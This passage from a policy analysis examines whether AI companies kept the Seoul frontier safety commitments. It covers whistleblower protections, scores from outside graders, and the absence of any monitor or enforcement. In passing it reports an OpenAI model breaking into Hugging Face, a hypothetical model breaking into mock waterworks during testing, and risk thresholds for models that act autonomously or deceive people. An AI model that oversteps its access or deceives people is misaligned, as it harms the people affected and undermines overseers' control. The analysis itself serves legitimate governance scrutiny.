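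The case concerned a memoir, not a safety report, so it is weak evidence of how Meta would treat an engineer who went to a regulator. But Meta scored zero on whether it states that such agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. Employees who wonder whether the company would enforce one against them have no such assurance, and there is a well-known case in which it did.

The evidence against the other two companies is weaker. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, but it said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, and outsiders cannot tell what the actual reason was. An AI engineer claims that Google dismissed him for protesting against military work, which Google denies. The institute lists another whistleblowing claim against Google, which a British judge rejected.

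The institute knew of no recent retaliation cases at Anthropic, and of none at all at Z.ai or Mistral. This is mildly encouraging about Anthropic, which has a public policy and a channel staff can use. It is almost no evidence about the other two, because people who have no safe way to complain may keep quiet. As a better test, the institute suggests checking whether at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

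### Legal protection in California and the European Union

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, now provides some of what the Seoul text leaves out. According to the Future of Life Institute, it bars retaliation against a "covered employee" who tells the authorities that a developer has violated the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. An Illinois law, SB 315, has matching provisions.

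An employee can therefore report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no rule. Reports that a company has violated its own safety framework should usually qualify too, because California can fine it for doing so. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, especially when frameworks are vague.

The law also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester would qualify, but an accountant who noticed that the company had never paid for a promised audit probably would not, and neither would most of the outside contractors who rated Anthropic's models while the filters were off. The law protects reports to the authorities, so it would not help someone who went to a newspaper.

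AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that laws protect disclosures about dangers to public safety, health and national security, regardless of how the danger arises. Such laws would help an employee who sees a serious risk but cannot yet say which rule it breaks or how bad the outcome would be.

The EU's whistleblowing directive protects a wider range of people. As OpenAI summarises it for European staff, it covers current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But it protects reports about breaches of EU law, so a danger that breaks no law may fall outside it. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act itself. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference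 work, this protection was due to start in August 2026.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists examples of a healthy risk culture, including reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, for instance by publishing it. These are not strict requirements, and Mistral, which has signed the code, had still not made its policy public as of June 2026. In 2025, campaigners wrote in *Call on AI Companies* that they had good reason to believe several companies' internal policies violated the directive. They offered details only in private, so the claim remains unproven.

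Staff at the Chinese signatories have the least protection. According to the institute, China has no regulatory framework for protecting AI safety whistleblowers. The institute also found no public whistleblowing policy at Z.ai.

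## How outside trackers scored the companies

The Midas Project, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute published the three main outside assessments of the signatories between February 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic came first in all three, but with only a B-, 34% and a C+. METR keeps an index of the companies' frameworks but does not grade them. The three graders used different evidence and standards, so a company can do well with one and badly with another.

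### The Midas Project's letter grades

The Midas Project published its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025, just after the deadline for publishing a framework. It checked the original sixteen signatories against five components of the pledge and gave each a letter grade. Jimmy Pham, its programme manager, did not want companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" they then failed to keep.

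Anthropic's B- was the highest grade, and six companies got an F. Six of the original signatories had not published even a draft framework for severe risks by then, so most of the Fs probably went to companies that had given the graders little or nothing to grade. The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete. It gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic credit for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own or deceive people.

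Using the same results, ITU counted six companies as having fully met the commitments, even though the top grade was a B-. This is probably because a company can include every component and still do some of them badly. Suppose the waterworks company had promised to hold back any model that posed "an unacceptable danger to water supplies". It would have a threshold, but nobody could tell when a model had reached it. A grader could reasonably count the threshold as included and still lower the company's grade.

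### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria they derived from the scheme of Campos and colleagues. For each criterion, a company could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero meant that the framework did not mention the subject, and 50% meant that it covered the subject decently but with important gaps. A company that wrote "we may" got a lower score than one that wrote "we will".

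The researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered most and calculated an average for each of four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and risk governance. Each area counts for a quarter of the total. One researcher scored risk governance, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

Their marks for internal audit show how much judgement the scoring took. Microsoft got 50% because it subjects its framework to independent internal audit but doesn't make clear whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only the procedures. G42 got 25% for promising audits of compliance alone, and OpenAI got zero.

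The table lists the companies by their risk governance score. Its last three columns show three of the criteria behind that score.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Executive risk officer | Management risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% | 90% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
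| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 50% |

OpenAI has three zeros here but still comes third for governance, because it scored 90% for both its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the researchers could not tell whether the officer is supposed to make decisions or challenge them, which are jobs for different people in the three lines model.

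The companies' frameworks typically explained how they would decide whether to develop or release a model much more fully than they explained who could push back on management. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their decision rules, but seven scored 10% or less for having anyone who could push back.

The "peer ceiling" in the last row is the score a hypothetical company would get if it matched the highest mark any real company got on each criterion. For governance, the hypothetical company would have G42's committee of managers, OpenAI's advisory group, Anthropic's risk officer, Microsoft's internal audit and Nvidia's safety drills, among other things.

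The ceiling helps rebut a company's claim that such promises are unrealistic, since at least one competitor has already made each of them. It is weaker evidence that one company could adopt them all, because some are incompatible. For example, Naver leaves the final decision to its board, while Microsoft leaves it to executive officers. The ceiling is also made up of promises, and nobody has shown that each one works even at the company that made it.

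These scores describe the companies' 2025 frameworks. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its online ratings, most recently in July 2026.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, the fourth, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, including test results, lawsuits and military contracts. They used public sources and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

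Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about. The Future of Life Institute did not tell them how to weigh the indicators within an area. It averaged their grades for each of six areas, then averaged the six results to get an overall score. It used the American grading scale, which runs from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
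|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (not a signatory) | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek (not a signatory) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral AI | F (0.33) | F | F |

Three of the four indicators under the institute's heading "governance and accountability", which sounds like paragraph VI, concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety before profit. The institute considers who owns risks and who oversees them under "safety frameworks", where risk governance is one of four indicators.

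Z.ai got a D- for safety frameworks although it had not published one. The reviewers gave it a little credit for its safety team and for signing relevant safety commitments. If those include the Seoul commitments, Z.ai got some of that credit for a promise it had not kept. xAI, which has published several versions of a framework, got a D, only one step higher.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a C for safety frameworks. The grade rose to a C+ that December, then to a B- even after the company had dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel also credited Anthropic with detailed definitions, a Responsible Scaling Officer and outside reviews of its risk reports, and it evidently gave these more weight. The reviewers' comments are therefore more useful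 than the grade to a reader who mainly wants to know whether a company would stop.

### The separate Seoul indicator

One of the 37 indicators covers the Seoul commitments. It records whether a company signed them, whether it has published a safety framework, and how far it has put that framework into practice. The table compares the Future of Life Institute's entries from late 2025 with those from July 2026.

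| Signatory | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | In progress | In progress |
| Google DeepMind | Published, extent unclear | In progress |
| Meta | Published, extent unclear | Substantially implemented |
| xAI | Substantially implemented | In progress |
| Z.ai | In progress | No framework published |
| Mistral AI | Not assessed | No framework published |

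xAI seems to have gone backwards, but its earlier entry rested on its own answer to the institute's survey, and in 2026 it did not answer. It had also replaced its framework in the meantime, and a new document may take time to put into practice. The change is therefore weak evidence that xAI became less careful.

The institute's earlier entry for Z.ai was probably a mistake. It recorded a published framework in late 2025, but METR's index listed none from the company that December, and Z.ai told the institute in 2026 that it had not published one.

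The entries for Anthropic and Meta match what the companies reported in the 2026 survey. Both chose "substantially implemented". Companies that chose this answer were asked to list whatever was still missing, but neither company's answer includes a list, as the institute reproduced them. Google DeepMind reported that it had fully implemented everything its policy required for the risks it had detected. The institute still entered "in progress" and gave no reason beside the entry.

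OpenAI marked itself "in progress". It may have done less than Anthropic and Meta, or it may have applied a stricter standard when it filled in the form. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it, so a company can score higher on this indicator by judging itself generously.

### Google DeepMind and G42 compared

The Midas Project graded Google and G42 in February 2025 and gave neither more than a B-. Ten months later, SaferAI put G42 ahead of Google DeepMind.

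| SaferAI score | Google DeepMind | G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 17% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 18% |
| Treating risks | 27% | 24% |
| Risk governance | 12% | 38% |
| Overall | 20% | 24% |

G42 leads Google DeepMind only because of its governance score. Google DeepMind is slightly ahead in the other three areas. G42 gained marks for its Frontier AI Governance Board and its promised audits, while Google DeepMind lost marks for not making clear who makes decisions and for phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The result does not depend much on SaferAI's weights. Governance counts for a quarter of the total, and Google DeepMind would overtake G42 only if that share fell below about an eighth.

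The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had similar complaints about Google DeepMind's governance but ranked it third of nine companies overall, partly because they counted work that SaferAI leaves out. Google DeepMind tests its models for dangerous abilities, lets outsiders test them too, and publishes safety research. It got a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI.

G42 does not appear in the institute's index. The institute mostly chooses companies with the most capable models, using a public leaderboard and evidence of continued investment, and includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. So G42's governance score, though higher than Google DeepMind's low score, is based on a document from February 2025, while there is a good deal of evidence about what Google DeepMind does. None of the three graders shows whether G42's board has ever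 delayed a model.

SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. A company advised by the people who later set the scoring criteria will know what they want to see, so G42's 38% may partly measure how well its framework fits SaferAI's idea of good governance. The scoring was not necessarily dishonest, and anyone can check that the framework names a committee and promises audits.

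### Promises and conduct

SaferAI can score a company too high if the company does not keep its promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to share test results. SaferAI would also score a company too low if it had careful procedures that it never published.

The researchers' reasonable reply is that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. A low score then means that the framework, as written, probably describes inadequate risk management. The scores are therefore a fair test of what a company has promised the public, which is much of what paragraph VII covers, but not a good test of paragraph VI, since a company can assign roles and resources without telling anyone.

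The Future of Life Institute also considers conduct, but only conduct that has become public. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, which on its scale means defined roles and only minor gaps. A month later, Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological weapons filters, which the institute could not have known about in June.

SaferAI's criteria also measure whether a company made a promise, not how good the promise is. The waterworks company could get high marks for a clear numerical threshold if it promised to hold back any model that broke into nine of the ten mock waterworks. A limit of three would be much safer but would score the same on that criterion. Similarly, a company could get credit for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor who knew little about AI.

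This makes promises easy to make, especially for a company that has no dangerous models yet. Larkfield could quickly raise its score a lot by writing that it will have a risk committee, an annual audit and a chief risk officer. It would have to do little to keep those promises until it built something dangerous. A company that releases powerful models every few months would have to act on the same promises immediately, and a detailed promise might expose it to legal claims. Still, most of the smaller signatories have not taken advantage of this. Magic scored 10% for governance and Cohere 7%, so G42 is more an exception than part of a pattern.

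### Weights and judgement

Anthropic ranks first in SaferAI's ratings, one point ahead of OpenAI, because of its much higher governance score. OpenAI did better at identifying and analysing risks, and it averages about 33% across the three areas other than governance, compared with 29% for Anthropic. If governance counted for less than about a fifth of the total, OpenAI would rank first.

Nobody can say that a quarter is the correct weight. A reader might choose a lower one if they think good decisions depend mostly on good tests, or a higher one if they worry about executives ignoring the tests. The best feature of Stelling and colleagues' method is that they publish their weights and the reasons for all 780 scores, so readers who disagree can work out their own ranking.

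The institute's experts each apply their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can see the evidence but not how the experts turned it into a grade. Anthropic got an A- for governance and accountability in July 2025, a B- that December and a B the following July. Changes in its practices, different evidence or a slightly different panel could explain the movement.

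Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published in December, to a C in July 2026, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. A C+ starts at 2.3, so a drop of 0.03 points looks like a decline in safety.

Rankings of similar companies also vary between graders. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, because it also counted evidence beyond the frameworks. The large gaps are more trustworthy, since Anthropic and OpenAI lead every one of these assessments that published scores for both, and companies without a framework do badly wherever they appear.

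The two trackers did not reach that agreement fully independently. For its safety frameworks grades, the institute used SaferAI's four indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected, although its own experts did the grading. SaferAI's criteria come from the scheme by Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos also worked on the scoring. An omission in the original scheme could therefore affect both sets of results.

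### The graders' own positions

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, warned a United Nations conference about AI's dangers the same week the institute published its grades. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel had challenged OpenAI over its framework.

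The institute says that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. That may be true of financial conflicts, but people who campaign for stricter rules are likely to have firm views about how strictly to grade. But the panel also includes Sharon Li, who works on the technical foundations of safe AI, and Yi Zeng, who runs a safety institute in Beijing. Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the campaigners graded companies lower than the other reviewers did.

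Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are harder to defend. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other records whether it endorsed the October 2025 open letter on superintelligence. A company could disagree with the letter and still be open about its models.

The reviewers hold strong opinions about superintelligence, but readers can check for themselves that xAI's procedures and Mistral's framework are missing. Those opinions matter more in how the reviewers turned facts into grades, such as the decision that no company deserved more than a C+ overall.

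### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts. The company publishes its models' weights, so businesses can adjust the models and build in the safety controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models provide a check because outsiders can examine them.

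Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is extremely difficult once anyone can download the weights. Outsiders can also study an open model in ways that OpenAI and Anthropic rarely allow with theirs, and the index has no indicator specifically for that benefit.

But the objection does not explain an F for safety frameworks or governance. Mistral could keep distributing its models the same way and still publish a framework, its whistleblowing policy and the name of whoever approves a release. The institute does not seem to have answered Mistral directly, but it says it applies the same absolute standards to companies of every size and region.

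A framework is arguably more important for open models, because a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A developer can test for dangerous misuse before it publishes the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that someone else could do with it.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he pointed out that more than half of them now answer it, when almost none wanted to at first. Answering a survey is a modest change, and xAI has stopped answering. It would be stronger evidence if a company changed its governance and cited a low grade as the reason.

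### Whether anyone measures paragraph VI

None of the three graders measures paragraph VI as a whole. SaferAI's risk governance score comes closest, because it covers who owns each risk, who challenges the decision-makers and who audits them. These criteria fit the strong reading of "roles" and "responsibilities". But the score also includes topics from paragraphs VII and VIII, such as public reporting and outside audits, and it is based only on what companies have written in their frameworks.

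There is no reliable measure of whether companies have kept their promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs. The institute's Seoul indicator comes closest because it covers whether companies have implemented their frameworks, but it relies heavily on the companies' own answers. The Midas Project's announcement of its results focuses on risk policies and thresholds and does not mention who inside the companies is accountable for them.

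Outsiders know least about the "sufficient resources" part of the pledge. SaferAI has no separate heading for staff or budgets. The institute asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff work in their safety research teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams without giving their sizes. Among the answers the institute reproduced, only Z.ai's gave a number, "10+".

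## Why no body monitors or enforces the commitments

The Seoul commitments do not make anyone responsible for checking whether companies keep them. Britain and South Korea announced the commitments, but the text does not give either government the job of supervising them. Private trackers therefore had to write their own criteria and work mostly from what the companies chose to publish.

### What the text leaves out

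The text lacks five things that would make it much easier to hold the companies to their word:

- a secretariat, meaning permanent staff who collect reports and chase the late ones
- a common form for reporting
- a date after the Paris summit for reviewing progress
- a way to complain that a company has broken a promise
- a penalty for breaking one.

The Seoul commitments give nobody the job of receiving complaints, and they contain no procedure for removing a company from the governments' list of signatories. Suppose an AI company's model breaks into four of ten mock waterworks in testing, and the company releases it without working safeguards. A tester who could prove this could go to a journalist, or to a regulator if the release broke a law, but she could not complain under the commitments. The company would probably stay on the list too.

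The companies promise to publish information and to share more sensitive details with trusted actors, but they do not agree to be supervised. In AGORA's copy, the trusted actors include "home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". The phrase "appointed body" is the closest the text comes to providing for a monitor, because a government could use it to nominate an agency to receive the details. But no government has to appoint one, and an appointed body would not have to do anything with what it received. "As appropriate" also gives a company wide discretion to decide that it has nothing to send.

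### The reasons on record

Before Seoul, the British government had already decided that voluntary measures should come first. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate" and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. As *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts, he also argued in that speech that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework". His government set up the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to test their models, but did not create a regulator.

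In February 2024, three months before Seoul, the government wrote that it expected every jurisdiction to want some mandatory rules for the most capable systems "in time", but it thought its existing approach was enough for the moment. Other governments were taking a similar approach. The White House had its voluntary commitments, and Canada had issued a voluntary code for developers of generative AI in 2023, as Wang and colleagues note.

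In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and stressed that they included companies from the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China.

The safety institutes employ people who can test frontier models, but the British institute's original mandate ruled out policing companies. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", that it will not declare any system "safe", and that it will not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Its exchange of information with companies would also be voluntary. The American institute was similar. The Centre for Future Generations' comparison, *The AI Safety Institute Network*, lists research, standards and international coordination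 as the functions of both institutes, and regulation as a function of the EU's AI Office.

The governments had some warning that companies might not keep voluntary commitments. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four major developers had agreed to let the British institute test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly.

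The summits also had no permanent staff. Belfield (2025) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024, that each summit's host government provides the secretariat. He proposed a permanent secretariat that would follow up with the companies between summits "to ensure they are keeping to their frontier AI safety commitments". Without one, the pledges that Britain and South Korea had collected fell due at a summit run by France, which had its own priorities.

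### What has to be inferred

None of these statements explains why the drafters left out a monitor. The most likely reason is that they wanted as many companies as possible to sign.

There is good evidence that the British government wanted signatories from a wide range of countries. Before the Bletchley summit, Sunak's team thought that any agreement without China's support would be far less meaningful, and in Seoul the government presented the signatories' geographical spread as a main achievement. The claim that a monitor would have driven companies away is only an inference, though a reasonable one. A Chinese company would have had trouble accepting checks by a British-run body, and an American company might have refused to open its records to a body that included China.

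Companies also resist inspection for commercial reasons. Belfield gives the example of the American pharmaceutical industry, which lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have secrets of similar value.

Neither host had much power over the signatories. Two of the twenty companies are headquartered in South Korea and none in Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, notes that firms based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could pass a law about models sold in its own market, but it could not have fined OpenAI for breaking its Seoul commitments.

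These reasons explain the lack of a penalty much better than the lack of a monitor. Nobody needs legal powers to check whether twenty companies have published a document, and METR has kept an index of the documents without any such powers. Belfield calls this the easiest kind of monitoring. A monitor could then compare each framework with the others and with the findings of institutes and auditors. For example, if a company had promised a certain level of security for a dangerous model, the monitor could check whether the model had it.

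Governments may have avoided even publishing a list of companies that had broken their commitments because they wanted things from those companies. The British institute depends on their goodwill for access to unreleased models, and ministers wanted investment. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests fear of losing foreign investment as one possible reason the Labour government, which took office in July 2024, was slow to legislate. Peter Kyle, its technology secretary, said some of these companies were spending more on innovation than the British state, and thought ministers should approach them with humility.

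### Paris and New Delhi

The safety frameworks were due at the Paris summit in February 2025, but by then the French hosts were mainly interested in other subjects. They organised the summit around five themes: public-interest AI, jobs, culture, global governance, and trust, safety and security. France also announced more than €109 billion in promised investment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS.

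Some people involved had hoped for a permanent institution. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit's preparations, had called for a World AI Organization to define binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The summit's final statement does not mention such an organization.

The statement mentions the Seoul pledges in half a sentence. The governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and add that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). According to a commentary on eTrade for all, a website about digital trade, "noting" something is just short of ignoring it. The governments neither recorded which companies had met the deadline nor set a new one for those that had missed it.

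That is a little harsh, because the leaders in Seoul had used the same verb. At that point, though, the companies had only just made their promises, so there was nothing to assess. By the Paris summit, the governments could have counted the frameworks.

At the end of the Seoul summit, the UK government announced that governments would develop proposals on shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. They missed that target too. The proposals would have helped anyone trying to judge the companies, because under paragraph II a company's thresholds should align with the relevant international agreements its home government has joined. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds for severe risks.

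South Korea, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates signed the statement, so five of the six governments with a signatory company at home at least took note of the pledges. The sixth, the United States, did not sign. Its vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, the rules may mostly benefit that company. Britain, which had helped to broker the pledges, did not sign either. A spokesperson said the statement "didn’t provide enough practical clarity on global governance", CSIS reports.

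Safety was even less prominent at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration of voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the agenda shifting from AI safety towards spreading the technology and using it for development. The United States did endorse this declaration, which Brookings took as a sign that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance of AI.

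Companies made new promises in New Delhi on different subjects. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports two voluntary commitments, the first being to gather evidence on how people use AI. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) adds that the companies will work on evaluations in many languages. A company could do all of this useful work without deciding what level of risk is too high. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

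Each summit host can launch a pledge that suits its own priorities, and no host has to report on the previous host's pledge. After the New Delhi summit, the non-profit Partnership on AI offered to fill part of this gap. Its *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* promised to track what companies and governments had agreed at every summit so far and how much of it they had carried out.

### Whether any government has checked

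No government seems to have published an assessment of whether the companies have kept the Seoul commitments. The change log on the UK government's page for the commitments lists only one update since publication, which added the four later signatories.

In the summer of 2025, during the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, British MPs asked the technology secretary whether he would talk to Google about its compliance, and for his assessment of its compliance in releasing that model. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on 7 July that "we expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute had ongoing discussions with all the major developers about their frameworks. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a copy of the exchange, she also welcomed a framework that Google had recently published. She did not say whether Google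 had complied.

A third question was what the government was doing to help ensure that all the signatories kept their promises. The answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was the same two sentences about expectations and discussions.

The discussions may well be useful, since a government institute that talks to a company every month could learn more about the company's safety work than any outside tracker, and might correct a problem quietly. But outsiders can't tell whether this happens, because Clark's answer would have been true even if the institute thought Google had broken some of the commitments.

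After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the government believed that companies' voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident". Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about the summer's incidents and set out the government's plans, including £115 million for biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving AI agents, but did not mention the Seoul commitments.

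### The case for a pledge without an enforcer

A voluntary pledge is quicker to agree than a law. The first sixteen companies signed the commitments less than seven months after the Bletchley summit, while the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, four and a half years after the EU published its white paper on AI in February 2020.

The pledge also reached companies that no single law could. The first sixteen companies came from six countries, including the United States and China, whose governments would have needed years to negotiate a treaty, if they managed it at all. International inspection tends to come late even when states agree on the need for it. Belfield points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957, but its members agreed on a model for inspections only in the early 1970s. Supporters of the Seoul commitments can argue that insisting on an inspector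 in 2024 would have meant no pledge.

Companies also needed room to experiment because the science was still young. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, praised the commitments in the UK government's press release for "offering flexibility to allow for change". If companies had faced fines, their lawyers would also have removed every promise the companies might fail to keep, possibly including the pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high.

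Several supporters expected law to follow. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said in the same press release that the commitments help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Some governments have since made parts of the pledges compulsory, and requiring a document by law is easier when most large developers already write it.

Britain itself has not gone that far. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Kyle said the party would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory, according to a briefing by ControlAI, which campaigns for an AI regulator. In office, the government agreed with a parliamentary committee that Britain needed a law specifically on AI. It promised to consult on one shortly and to give the institute a legal basis, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response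 to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

By November 2026, Britain still had no law on frontier AI. When an MP suggested in May that voluntary commitments were not enough, Narayan pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

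The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was more doubtful in December. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models and was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). His concern about access is serious, since developers could release their models elsewhere first. But the EU had already passed such a law, so a group of countries can do it, and a single country with a large enough market may be able to as well.

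### The case against

A company could get most of the benefit of the Seoul commitments on the day it signed. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, said in the press release that he looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in Paris. In December 2025, METR's index still listed no framework from Inflection. Hoffman may have been sincere, but the governments gave Inflection the same public credit as the companies that went on to write a framework.

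The lack of enforcement is unfair to companies that spend money on keeping their word. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also argues that competition weakens such commitments, because when one company lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several systems of AI governance and finds that frontier companies' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design among them. It concludes that "self-reporting with no external verification is the sole accountability mechanism". This is slightly too strong, because METR has checked some of Anthropic's reports, though only with the company's agreement. The paper rates the commitments as "strained" instead of "failing" because companies sometimes correct themselves.

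Its main example is OpenAI's decision in mid-2024 to dissolve its superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. No outside body had to respond. The decision may not have broken the Seoul commitments, which do not require a company to keep any particular team. But the companies promised "sufficient resources" in paragraph VI, and a monitor could have asked OpenAI who would take over the team's work.

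Because nobody can settle disputes over the text, each company can rely on its own reading. Google could treat an "experimental" release as less than a full one, and Anthropic could drop most of its promise to pause while arguing that its policy had evolved. Signatories with no framework could claim that they build no frontier AI. Some of these arguments are better than others, but nobody can issue a binding ruling, so the same disagreements recur with each new model. A panel that issued non-binding opinions would have helped, because the next company would have known how its excuse was likely to be received.

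The committee of MPs reached a similar view of Britain's arrangements in November 2026. They wrote that while companies cooperate only by choice, the government cannot be sure of seeing new models before the public does or of hearing about incidents. Nor can it be sure that anything will happen if it thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees. The lack of guaranteed action matters most, because the institute could find that a model is dangerous and the company could still release it.

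Narayan made a strong argument for enforcement in his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that Britain's early laws against child labour in factories "achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them". In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. By his account this was far too few, but it established that someone had to inspect the mills. The British institute has more than a hundred technical experts and only twenty signatories, so it has the capability that the state lacked then, but it has no power to demand access.

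### The G7's reporting form

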